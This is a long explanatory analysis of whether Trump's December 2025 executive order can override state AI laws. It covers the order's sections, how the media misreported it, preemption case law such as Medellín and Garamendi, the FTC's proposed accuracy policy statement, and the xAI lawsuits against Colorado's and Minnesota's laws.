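# Whether Trump's December 2025 executive order can override state AI laws

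## What the order says and what the headlines said

Executive Order 14365, which US President Donald Trump signed on 11 December 2025, does not override any state law on artificial intelligence (AI). It calls for federal lawsuits, grant conditions, agency statements and a draft bill. These measures could lead courts or Congress to override some state laws, or pressure states to drop them.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal departments and agencies that work under the president. It binds outsiders, including state governments and companies, only where the Constitution or a statute gives it that force. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law preempts, or displaces, state law that conflicts with it, and courts will then refuse to apply the state law. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, and a federal agency sometimes can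 by issuing a regulation under powers Congress gave it, but a president's policy preference does not preempt state law. According to *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, state laws must be consistent with the Constitution and federal statutes "regardless of White ...".

Several large news outlets nevertheless reported that Trump had banned or blocked state AI laws.

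### Two failures in Congress and a leaked draft

The Brennan Center counted more than 149 key AI laws that at least 40 states enacted between 2019 and the summer of 2025, under both Republican and Democratic governments.

Republicans in Congress tried twice that year to block state AI regulation by statute, the usual way to override state law. They first put a 10-year moratorium in Trump's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to strip it out. They then sought a similar provision in the annual defence policy bill. Congress rejected that too, despite heavy pressure from the White House and the tech industry, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that the defence-bill effort collapsed about a week before Trump signed the order.

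A draft of the executive order, titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", leaked in November, as Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* noted. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute on AI law, found the draft and the signed version virtually identical in substance. But the White House had softened the tone. It removed an attack on SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, and a dismissive reference to "purely speculative" worries about catastrophic risk. It also added a mention of child safety.

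The administration gave its reasons in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It first argued that state legislatures had introduced over 1,000 AI bills, and that complying with many different laws burdens companies in ways their foreign competitors escape. It also argued that the "most restrictive States should not be allowed to dictate national AI policy". Trump accused some states of trying to "embed DEI ideology into AI models" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion), and predicted that China would "easily catch us in the AI race" without a single federal standard.

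The figure of 1,000 counts bills introduced. At the signing, David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, repeated it and added that over 100 had passed. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) called the claim disputed and noted that it appears in the November draft but not in the signed order.

### Who must do what, and by when

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, has nine sections and a little under 1,400 words. All of its instructions are addressed to federal officials, and none requires a state to do anything or to stop doing anything.

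| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | 30 days (10 January 2026) |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that names "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice making states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
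| 5(b) | All executive departments and agencies | Assess whether they may attach AI conditions to their discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on AI and deceptive practices | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
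| 8 | Sacks and the president's science adviser | Draft a bill for Congress that preempts state AI laws | None |

Section 1 states the order's purpose. Trump complains of a patchwork of 50 regimes, of states that require "ideological bias" in models, and of states that regulate beyond their borders. He singles out only one state law, Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination, which he says "may even force AI models to produce false results". Section 2 states the policy in a single sentence, which commits the United States to AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

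Under section 3, the AI Litigation Task Force, a group within the Justice Department, is meant to challenge state AI laws that are "inconsistent" with that sentence. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025), objected that the department cannot sue a state merely because its law conflicts with the order. He is right about the law, but he gives the section too little credit. It tells the Task Force to argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The Attorney General can therefore use the policy to choose which states to sue, but the department's lawyers still need a separate legal ground, and a judge decides whether they win.

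The Commerce list under section 4 must include at least state laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that compel companies to disclose information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Commerce may also list state laws it approves of. Listing a law does not void it, but under section 5(a) the state can lose money from the federal broadband programme that is not for building networks. Section 5(b) covers discretionary grants more broadly, but it only requires agencies to determine whether they "may" refuse those grants to states that enact conflicting laws, or require states that already have such laws to sign a binding agreement not to enforce them during the grant period.

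Early readers confused the order's provision on broadband money with its provision on other grants. National Law Review's *Executive Overreach or Innovation Savior* (2025) said states could keep their broadband money by signing a binding agreement, but that agreement applies to the other grants.

Sections 6 and 7 come closest to preemption, at least in name. The FCC chairman must begin a proceeding "to determine whether to adopt" a federal standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission could decide against one, and the deadline to begin the proceeding doesn't start running until Commerce publishes its list. The FTC chairman has the firmer task of explaining when state laws that require changes to truthful outputs "are preempted" by the federal ban on deceptive business practices. But the explanation will be a policy statement, which announces how an agency reads the law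 and lacks the binding force of a regulation.

Trump asks for what the headlines described only in Section 8, which requires Sacks and the science adviser to write a bill that preempts state AI laws. Congress can ignore the bill, and Bullock thought that was by far the most likely outcome.

Three phrases in the order mark its limits. In section 1, Trump concedes that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard. Section 5(a) requires Commerce to withhold the broadband money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so the department can't withhold money that a statute entitles a state to receive. Section 9 requires officials to carry out the whole order "consistent with applicable law". That phrase is a stock disclaimer and reveals little about this order in particular; Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump’s AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* observed that such caveats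 appear at the end of almost any executive order. The line about Congress is more revealing because it isn't standard language, and the order was meant to start work without Congress.

### The child-safety exception

Sacks told reporters at the signing that the administration would leave child-safety laws alone: "Kid safety, we're going to protect. We're not pushing back on that." Many accounts of the order then listed child safety as exempt.

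The exemption is much narrower than that. In section 8(b), Trump bars the bill's drafters from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data-centre infrastructure (except for general permitting reforms), and on state governments' own use of AI. Sections 3 and 5 have no such exception, so the Task Force could sue a state over a law that protects children from chatbots, and an agency could withhold a grant because of one, without violating the order. The National Education Policy Center likened the claim of a general exemption to effective misinformation, with "a kernel of fact at its core".

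According to Bullock, some right-leaning commentators replied that agencies would use their discretion to avoid child safety laws. Officials may do so, and Sacks's remark at the signing ceremony is some evidence for it, but that remark isn't binding. Bullock also doubted that a blanket policy of avoiding them would be workable, because "child safety" is a loose category and states could redraft many of the laws the White House most dislikes to fit it.

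### Banned, blocked, targeted

Here is how some of the coverage of 11 and 12 December compares with the text.

Waldenberg, Gold and Duffy repeated the claim in the first sentence of their CNN article, *Trump signs executive order blocking states from enforcing their own regulations*, where they wrote that the order "blocks states from enforcing their own regulations around artificial intelligence". This is wrong, because on 12 December any state attorney general could enforce any AI law then in force exactly as on 10 December.

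Semafor's *Trump signs executive order banning states from regulating AI* (2025) corrects its headline in the text. The first sentence describes an order "aimed at banning" state regulation, and two paragraphs later the article states that the order "cannot override state laws". CBS News' *Trump signs executive order to block "excessive" state AI regulations* also has a stronger headline than its opening, which describes an order "aimed at restricting" states. In *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*, an Associated Press article published by PBS, Jesse Bedayn (2025) accurately described an order "pressuring states not to regulate", which doesn't support the word "override" in the headline. Axios had a sound headline ("targeting state AI laws"), but its opening line described an order "to override" them.

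Even Lawfare, a site on law and national security, overstated the order. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) gave a largely faithful summary of each section, but its subheading described an order "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of state rules.

The pattern suggests that most of the reporters had read the order and that the error crept in with the verb. "Bans" and "blocks" describe a legal effect that has already happened. "Seeks to block" describes an aim, and leaves open whether a court or Congress will go along. "To block" can mean either, and a hurried reader will take it as the first. Other outlets found room for the distinction in the same few words. Bloomberg's headline had Trump "Seeking to Limit" state regulation, and Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025), an NPR story, carried the further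 line "It may not be legal". (NPR erred slightly in the other direction. It reported that the Commerce Secretary would "study whether" he could withhold broadband money, while section 5(a) orders him to withhold it as far as the law allows.)

The National Law Review warned businesses that state AI laws stay enforceable until courts rule otherwise, and that ignoring them because of the order could cost millions in fines.

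### Did the White House invite the misreading?

On 8 December, three days before signing the order, Trump announced it on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that "There must be only One Rulebook" if the United States was to keep its lead in AI, and promised "a ONE RULE Executive Order this week", as Route Fifty's *‘AI Week’ crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025) reported. The order contains no rulebook, although a reader of that post would expect one.

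The order sets up no federal office that approves AI models, and it removes no state requirement. But in the Oval Office, Trump told reporters, "We want to have one central source of approval", according to a Reuters story that Arab News ran as *Trump signs order aimed at curbing state AI laws* (2025). Hendrix recorded him complaining that companies could not be expected to go to California, New York and Illinois, and that with 50 approvals to collect "you could forget it". White House aide Will Scharf, introducing the order, spoke of "decisive action to ensure that AI can operate within a single national framework". The order's web address on the White House site, which Masnick linked to, kept the draft's phrase about "eliminating" state-law obstruction.

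Other White House statements were accurate. The fact sheet uses verbs like "directs" and "calls for". Sacks told Trump that the order "gives your administration tools to push back" on the worst state rules while Congress worked on a framework, and later wrote that it "does not mean the Administration will challenge every State AI law". Trump's own words explain where "ban" and "override" came from, but they don't excuse the outlets, which had the text of the order. Axios quoted from it in its report on the signing.

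### The corrections

The earliest prominent correction came from Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, before the order was signed. Within hours of Trump's post on 8 December, he wrote on X: "An executive order doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action." He added that Congress "could, theoretically, preempt states through legislation". He repeated the point at Florida Atlantic University on 15 December, after the signing. Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump's executive order* quotes his response to people who thought the order blocked the states. "It doesn't," he said. "You should read it and see."

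DeSantis had a stake in this because he was promoting his own AI bill, but people with quite different interests agreed with him. Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, quoted in Government Technology, said that an executive order "cannot create law and cannot preempt state authority". Masnick, who would prefer one federal rule to a collection of state ones, compared executive orders to memos that tell federal employees how to do their jobs, and accused the New York Times, CNN, CNBC, NBC and the Guardian of failing a basic civics test. Bullock gave the most exact description, saying that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws" and does not purport to. Even Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who welcomed the order as an "incredibly important first step", called on Congress to supply the long-term clarity that "only Congress can deliver".

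Commentators disagreed about how much the order would matter anyway. The Brennan Center dismissed it as "little more than political theater", arguing that it gives agencies no new legal powers and that most state AI laws are legally sound. Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, told NPR that the "chilling effect" on states would be huge even if courts overturned everything in the order, because legislators would fear becoming a target. Bullock also took the pressure seriously, and thought the funding conditions in section 5 had the most potential to change what states do, particularly in conservative states with small budgets and large rural populations.

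## Who can displace a state law: Congress, the president and federal agencies

Congress can displace state law, and so can federal agencies, through regulations, if Congress gave them the power. Courts only decide whether displacement has happened. A judge who refuses to apply a state law is applying some higher law, which may be a statute, a regulation, a treaty or the Constitution. The popular claim that only Congress or the courts can preempt state law works as a reply to "Trump banned state AI laws", but it is inexact because it omits agencies and treats courts as a source of preemption.

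The condition on agencies matters most for the order. In a 1986 case that the FCC lost, the Supreme Court wrote that without a grant from Congress an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone override a state. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), which those two digital-rights groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed with the FTC, quotes that line. It also cites cases that an agency won. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court held that a federal safety standard letting carmakers choose among restraint systems blocked a lawsuit faulting Honda for leaving out an airbag. But that standard was a binding regulation, and Congress had clearly given the Transportation Department the power to write it.

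A president acting alone generally cannot displace a state law. Two Supreme Court decisions, issued five years apart, show the limits of the president's power to do so.

### Medellín: a memorandum that did not bind Texas

In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had breached the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations by not telling 51 named Mexican nationals of their rights under it. The court held that they were entitled to a fresh review of their convictions and sentences, even if they had raised the issue too late under state rules. One of them was José Ernesto Medellín, whom a Texas court had sentenced to death for murder.

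In a memorandum to his Attorney General on 28 February 2005, President George W. Bush declared that the United States would meet its obligations under the ruling "by having State courts give effect to the decision". Medellín cited the ruling and the memorandum in a petition to the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, but the court dismissed it under the state's limits on repeat petitions.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five of the six justices in the majority, first held that the international ruling was not itself enforceable in American courts. The treaties behind it were "non-self-executing", meaning they bind the country internationally but become domestic law only if Congress passes a statute implementing them. Congress had passed none. The case therefore depended on the memorandum, which the Bush administration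 argued the president could use "to establish binding rules of decision that preempt contrary state law".

Roberts answered with *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Under *Youngstown*, a president's power to act must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's authorisation. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in a "zone of twilight" and must rely on his own constitutional powers. If he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, his power is "at its lowest ebb".

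The administration argued that the memorandum belonged in the top category because the treaties implicitly authorised Bush to carry them out. Roberts put it in the bottom one because the Senate had ratified the treaties on the understanding that they would have no domestic effect by themselves, and Bush was trying to give them that effect on his own. The administration also argued that Congress had acquiesced in such actions, but Roberts found no earlier president who had tried to displace state law this way. In a similar dispute with Paraguay in 1998, the government had told the Court that it could use "only persuasion", not "legal compulsion". Medellín himself cited the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, but Roberts wrote that this authority "allows the President to execute the laws, not make them".

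Roberts called Bush's aims "plainly compelling", but they didn't change the outcome. He also kept the ruling narrow. In a footnote, he agreed with the dissenters that it was hard to believe a president could never set aside state law under a ratified treaty.

(The lawyer who argued the case for Texas was Ted Cruz, then the state's solicitor general. As a senator in 2025, he introduced the idea of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and he went through Congress to get it.)

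### Garamendi: agreements that did displace a California law

The best precedent for a president seeking to displace a state law is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003, available on FindLaw). A 1999 California law required every insurer doing business in the state to disclose all policies that it or any related company had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law was meant to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs collect on policies the Nazis had confiscated or insurers had never paid. An insurer that refused to disclose them would lose its licence.

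President Bill Clinton's administration was pursuing the same goal by negotiation. In July 2000 Clinton and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, signed an agreement under which Germany's government and companies would put 10 billion Deutschmarks into a compensation fund. Insurance claims would go through a voluntary international commission. Clinton's deputy treasury secretary had already warned California that its law could wreck the deal, but the state's insurance commissioner said he would enforce the law fully.

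The Court held by five votes to four that California could not enforce its law. Justice David Souter wrote that "valid executive agreements are fit to preempt state law, just as treaties are". An executive agreement is a deal that a president makes with a foreign government without a Senate vote. These agreements had no clause overriding state law, so Souter looked for a conflict between California's method and the president's. He found an obvious one, writing that California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves". He added that California had only a weak interest in insurance policies that European companies had sold to Europeans at least 55 years earlier.

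So a president's policy can sometimes displace a state law without a vote in Congress. To use *Garamendi* for AI, the Trump administration would presumably start from the race with China, which Trump gave as a reason for the order. But *Garamendi* relied on agreements with foreign governments, and on a practice of settling such claims that went back over 200 years. In *Medellín*, Roberts confined the earlier claims-settlement cases to that "narrow set of circumstances". Trump's order contains no agreement with a foreign government. It states a domestic policy on how much to regulate an industry, and the state laws it opposes deal with discrimination and consumer protection, where states have a much stronger claim to regulate than California had over pre-war European insurance.

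Congress's record also weakens the case for the order. In *Garamendi*, Souter noted that Congress had not expressed disapproval of the president's approach. Here, Congress twice refused in 2025 to enact the policy that Trump then adopted by order. A rejected bill doesn't forbid anything, so a court might still place the order in the zone of twilight. But in *Youngstown* the Court counted Congress's 1947 rejection of a seizure power against Truman.

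The order is therefore much closer to Bush's memorandum than to Clinton's agreements. It is weaker than the memorandum in one respect, because it instructs only federal officials, whereas Bush tried to direct state courts. If a company cited the order as a defence in a Colorado court, the judge would find nothing in it to apply. Whether an agreement on AI with a foreign government could displace state law is a harder question.

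### The FTC's theory

The president can't displace state laws alone, so the order relies on agencies, and the FTC has made the most public progress. On 1 July 2026, nearly four months after the order's deadline, it proposed the policy statement that section 7 calls for. The commission voted 2–0, according to its announcement, and the public had until 31 July to comment.

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Two law firms' summaries, Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* and Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), set out the argument, which runs as follows:

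1. AI companies tell customers, outright or by implication, that their systems give the best output the technology allows. Users therefore expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise.
2. A company that deliberately steers its system towards some other goal, without telling users, deceives them. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions. Ordinary errors, or "hallucinations", don't count.
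3. A state law can push a company into doing this. The FTC points to Colorado, whose original AI act required companies to avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts (worse results for one group, even if nobody intended them). It has similar worries about the revised act, which may make developers liable for discrimination by their customers.
4. Obeying a state law is no defence to a charge of deception under federal law.
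5. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers therefore conflicts with the FTC Act, which displaces that law to the extent of the conflict.

The FTC concedes that the Act does not expressly preempt state law. It relies instead on conflict preemption, which courts infer when nobody could obey both laws or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve.

Parts of this are ordinary consumer protection. If a company sells a model as neutral but secretly designs it to slant its answers, existing deception law may well apply, and even the three digital-rights groups say so. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, supports several elements as "sound, well-established" law but objects that others depart significantly from the commission's usual analysis.

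The FTC offers less evidence about what users expect. It cites one developer's finding that users accept AI output without further checking over 90% of the time. That shows that people rely on these systems, but not that they expect accuracy to come before every other aim. The digital-rights groups pointed out that the FTC offers no survey or complaint data, and that the companies quoted in its footnotes make different promises. xAI advertises its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes its model Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

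### Three objections and a reply

Critics first objected that a policy statement isn't a rule. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from a privacy research and advocacy group, called the proposal an attempt to get around the legislative process and argued that the federal government must legislate if it wants to preempt state AI laws. That goes a little too far, since a valid regulation can also preempt state laws. But a policy statement can't preempt them. The FTC Act distinguishes general statements of policy from rules that define unlawful practices "with specificity", and the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that agencies' policy statements lack the force of law.

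Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cited a 2010 federal appeals court ruling as a precedent. The FCC had adopted a policy statement on open access to the internet in 2005, and three years later it tried to enforce those principles against the cable company Comcast for interfering with file-sharing traffic. The court threw out the FCC's order and wrote, "Policy statements are just that—statements of policy."

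The groups next objected that Congress never gave the FTC this power, so even a formal rule would fail. The only preemption case the FTC cites, *Schneidewind* (1988), concerned a Michigan law on the finances of natural-gas pipelines. In that case, Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate gas rates and facilities, whereas the deception ban is one general sentence that covers every trade. The groups also invoked the major-questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. Bullock found no earlier case in which the FTC had used the ban to preempt a state civil-rights or consumer-protection law.

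These two objections defeat the idea that the FTC can void a state law by announcement, but not quite the underlying argument that the federal ban on deception can override state law. The ban is an act of Congress, so it displaces conflicting state law whether or not an agency has issued anything. If a state ordered companies to deceive their customers, a court could refuse to apply that law without giving the FTC's opinion any weight. The argument therefore depends on whether any state law requires deception.

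The FTC weakens its own case on that point by accepting that a company can change what users expect if it tells them, clearly and persistently, that its system puts some goal ahead of accuracy. A developer in Colorado could therefore adjust its model to satisfy the state, tell users that it has done so, and obey both laws. Steptoe described this route. Bullock had made the same argument in December 2025 about Colorado's original law, adding that it prohibited only "unlawful" discrimination and didn't appear to require false outputs. The digital-rights groups made a similar case about the revised law, which requires documentation and notices to consumers, and said that the FTC had identified no state law that requires deception.

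The FTC's announcement went further than its legal argument. The agency said that Colorado's act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" and that "such a law" is impliedly preempted. But a law can pressure companies to alter outputs without requiring them to deceive anyone.

EPIC argued the opposite. It said that ignoring a state anti-bias law is more likely to deceive reasonable consumers than following it, because they expect companies to obey the law and not to discriminate. It cited a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing doesn't discriminate. A poll about which laws people want is weak evidence of what they think a product does, so EPIC is open to the same criticism as the FTC. Its better evidence is the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, in which the commission found that careless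 use of facial recognition had caused substantial injury to consumers, especially women and Black, Asian and Latino customers. On that reading, the FTC Act and state anti-bias laws have similar aims.

Arnold & Porter sketched the FTC's best reply, which is to drop the claim of direct conflict and argue that the state law is an obstacle to federal law. Developers who fear liability in Colorado might alter outputs in many small ways that are hard to explain fully to users or to manage consistently. The state law would then make undisclosed distortion more likely, even though it doesn't require any. The FTC's disclosure requirements support this argument, since a line buried in the terms of service would not satisfy them.

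This is a serious argument, but it needs a judge to accept the FTC's broad idea of distortion and to find that honest but imperfect disclosure would frustrate Congress's purpose in banning deception. The obstacle in *Garamendi* was much more concrete, because the federal government was in the middle of a negotiation and its officials could say how California was disrupting it. The argument might work against a state law that forbade companies to tell users about the changes, but it looks weak against one that requires notices to consumers.

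A case could also fail on free-speech grounds. The digital-rights groups mainly objected that a federal accuracy standard would violate the First Amendment by letting the FTC decide what AI systems may output. Arnold & Porter expected the FTC to answer that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the amendment doesn't protect.

According to the latest official record, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal. Its Federal Register entry gave no effective date as of 31 August. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the comments would help the commission "formulate a final policy". A final version would have no more legal force than the draft but, as EPIC argued, a developer that fears a federal investigation may hesitate to obey a state law that no court has blocked.

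### The FCC's missing power

Section 6 of the order asks the FCC to consider a potentially stronger measure, a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. If the FCC adopted one as a binding regulation within its powers, it would displace conflicting state laws. Bullock thought the likely targets were transparency laws for the most advanced models, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

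The FCC would struggle to show that preempting state AI laws is "within its powers". The Communications Act lets it regulate telecommunications services, and AI doesn't become one by reaching users over a network. FCC chairman Brendan Carr had said that the agency was "taking a look" at whether the Act might extend to AI. Bullock reported that experts almost universally think it doesn't. They include Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, who called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Courts have also become more skeptical of agencies that claim new powers under old statutes, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

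State AI laws had come up at the FCC before the agency could have acted on the order. One week after Trump signed it, EPIC and two other groups filed reply comments in an existing FCC proceeding on barriers to building wireline networks. EPIC said the comments were about the agency's attempt to preempt state AI policy. Section 6 of the order calls for a separate proceeding, whose deadline depends on the Commerce list.

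### Back to Congress

None of these limits applies to Congress, which can preempt state AI laws whenever it has the votes. Section 8 of the order calls for a bill, and the digital-rights groups read that as a sign that the drafters knew a policy statement couldn't preempt those laws.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its legislative recommendations, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. One recommendation is in tension with the FTC's plan. According to the three groups, it would let Americans seek redress when federal agencies try to censor expression on AI platforms or dictate the information those platforms provide, and the groups accused the FTC of doing this.

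The recommendations have no more legal force than the order. Under the process Roberts described in *Medellín*, both houses must pass a bill, and the president must sign it or Congress must override his veto. When EPIC filed its comments on 31 July, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI legislation. Opposition in 2025 had come from Republicans as well as Democrats, and EPIC cites letters from 17 Republican governors and 36 state attorneys general. State legislators have kept introducing AI bills, with around 1,400 in the first half of 2026.

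The House has a preemption bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its savings clauses, which list the state laws it would leave standing, matter as much as its preemption clause. The effect on state laws also depends on whether Congress sets a floor, which states may exceed but not undercut, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. The White House has wanted a ceiling since the first moratorium.

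## The lawsuits over Colorado's and Minnesota's laws

Until Congress passes a preemption bill, the administration's most direct way to stop a state AI law is to persuade a judge to block it. By early December 2026 the Justice Department had taken part in two cases, one over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and one over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" photographs of real people. Elon Musk's company xAI filed both. Colorado has since replaced its law and an appeals court has put Minnesota's on hold, but no court has ruled that either law is unconstitutional.

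### What the AI Litigation Task Force can do

The Attorney General created the Task Force on 9 January 2026, one day before the order's deadline. The founding memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), makes challenging state AI laws the group's "sole responsibility". The Attorney General or a designee chairs it, and its members come from the department's leadership offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. The group is to consult White House advisers about which state laws "warrant challenge".

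The Task Force cannot suspend a law itself. It can sue a state, join an existing suit, or send a judge the federal government's views. In each case, its lawyers need a legal ground outside the order.

*Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, a guide by the law firm Baker Botts, lists three steps before a state law is affected: the Commerce Department refers the law to the Task Force, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. The first step turned out to be optional, because the Justice Department joined the Colorado case in April, when Commerce still hadn't published its list.

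The hard part for a challenger is getting an injunction, which would suspend the law during the lawsuit. The judge asks whether the challenger is likely to win and whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, meaning harm that a later victory couldn't undo. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. A challenger can therefore lose at this stage even if its constitutional argument is good, as xAI did twice in Minnesota.

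### Cantaloupes, pork and AI models

The order first tells the Task Force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has passed no law. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

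Discrimination is easier to prove than an excessive burden, but the claim rarely fits AI laws. Bullock noted that even supporters of the argument usually accept that the laws they dislike treat local and out-of-state companies alike. They rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona requirement that cantaloupes grown in the state also be packed there. Under *Pike*, a law that treats both groups alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its supposed local benefits.

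Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, applied this test to AI in September 2025. It argued that state proposals such as New York's RAISE Act burden developers across the country and are unlikely to deliver the large safety benefits claimed for residents. If the benefits are close to zero, even a moderate burden could be excessive.

Bullock answered that whether a safety law will work is a policy judgement, and that New York's legislature had made that judgement by an overwhelming majority. He also noted that Arizona's only interest in *Pike* was to protect and promote its melon growers. The Court expressly distinguished that interest from safety, where it had long accepted local regulation.

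A more recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), makes the argument harder still. Farmers challenged a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even if they were raised in other states. Nearly all the affected farms were outside California, and the farmers complained that the state was in effect setting rules for the whole industry. AI developers have a similar complaint, since a company that sells one model nationwide may end up building it to suit the strictest state. The Court rejected the farmers' challenge, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "policy choices like these usually belong to the people and their elected representatives."

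Bullock read *Ross* to mean that a state law generally survives unless it purposefully discriminates against outsiders. That slightly overstates the ruling, because six of the nine justices wrote or joined separate opinions that preserved the *Pike* test. A developer with good evidence of high costs and negligible benefits could still bring a claim. Bullock acknowledged that the Task Force might win a case of this kind somewhere, most plausibly against a state that exempted its own AI companies. But the argument looks weak against the laws that the administration and its allies have complained about.

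The order's second ground is conflict with existing federal regulations, but there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. Bullock added that a company facing high costs under a plausibly preempted state law could have sued without the department's help, and he knew of no such suit against the most prominent state laws.

The Justice Department used neither of these grounds in Colorado.

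### Colorado: what the law required and why xAI sued

Colorado enacted SB 24-205 in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and education. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) summarised the duties in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. Developers had to disclose how they had trained a system and what discrimination it might cause. Businesses using a system had to adopt a risk-management programme, carry out impact assessments and tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them.

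The law also exempted the use of an AI system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" from its definition of discrimination. This exemption became central to the federal case.

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect on 30 June. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the court docket, counts six constitutional claims. The company argued that Colorado was forcing developers to promote the state's views on subjects like racial justice, in violation of the First Amendment. It also argued that the law was too vague, denied people equal protection and burdened interstate commerce.

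### The department's equal protection argument

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* said this appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

The department did not argue that the order preempted Colorado's law. It argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which has bound the states since 1868. According to Cooper and colleagues, it made two arguments:

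- **The law compelled discrimination.** A company liable for unequal effects would adjust its system until the results for each group came out closer together, and would have to take race or sex into account to do so.
- **The law authorised discrimination.** The diversity exemption let companies deliberately favour some groups.

The first argument is ambitious because accepting it in full would put much more than AI regulation in doubt. Federal employment law has long allowed claims over practices that unintentionally disadvantage one group. The second argument rests on the wording of the exemption and looks stronger, but it threatens less of the law, since a court might strike out the exemption and leave the duties to assess and disclose risks in place.

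The department may also have chosen the equal protection argument for a practical reason. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. Domenico let the department join on that basis, without judging the merits of its argument. xAI's Commerce Clause claim would not have given the department the same right.

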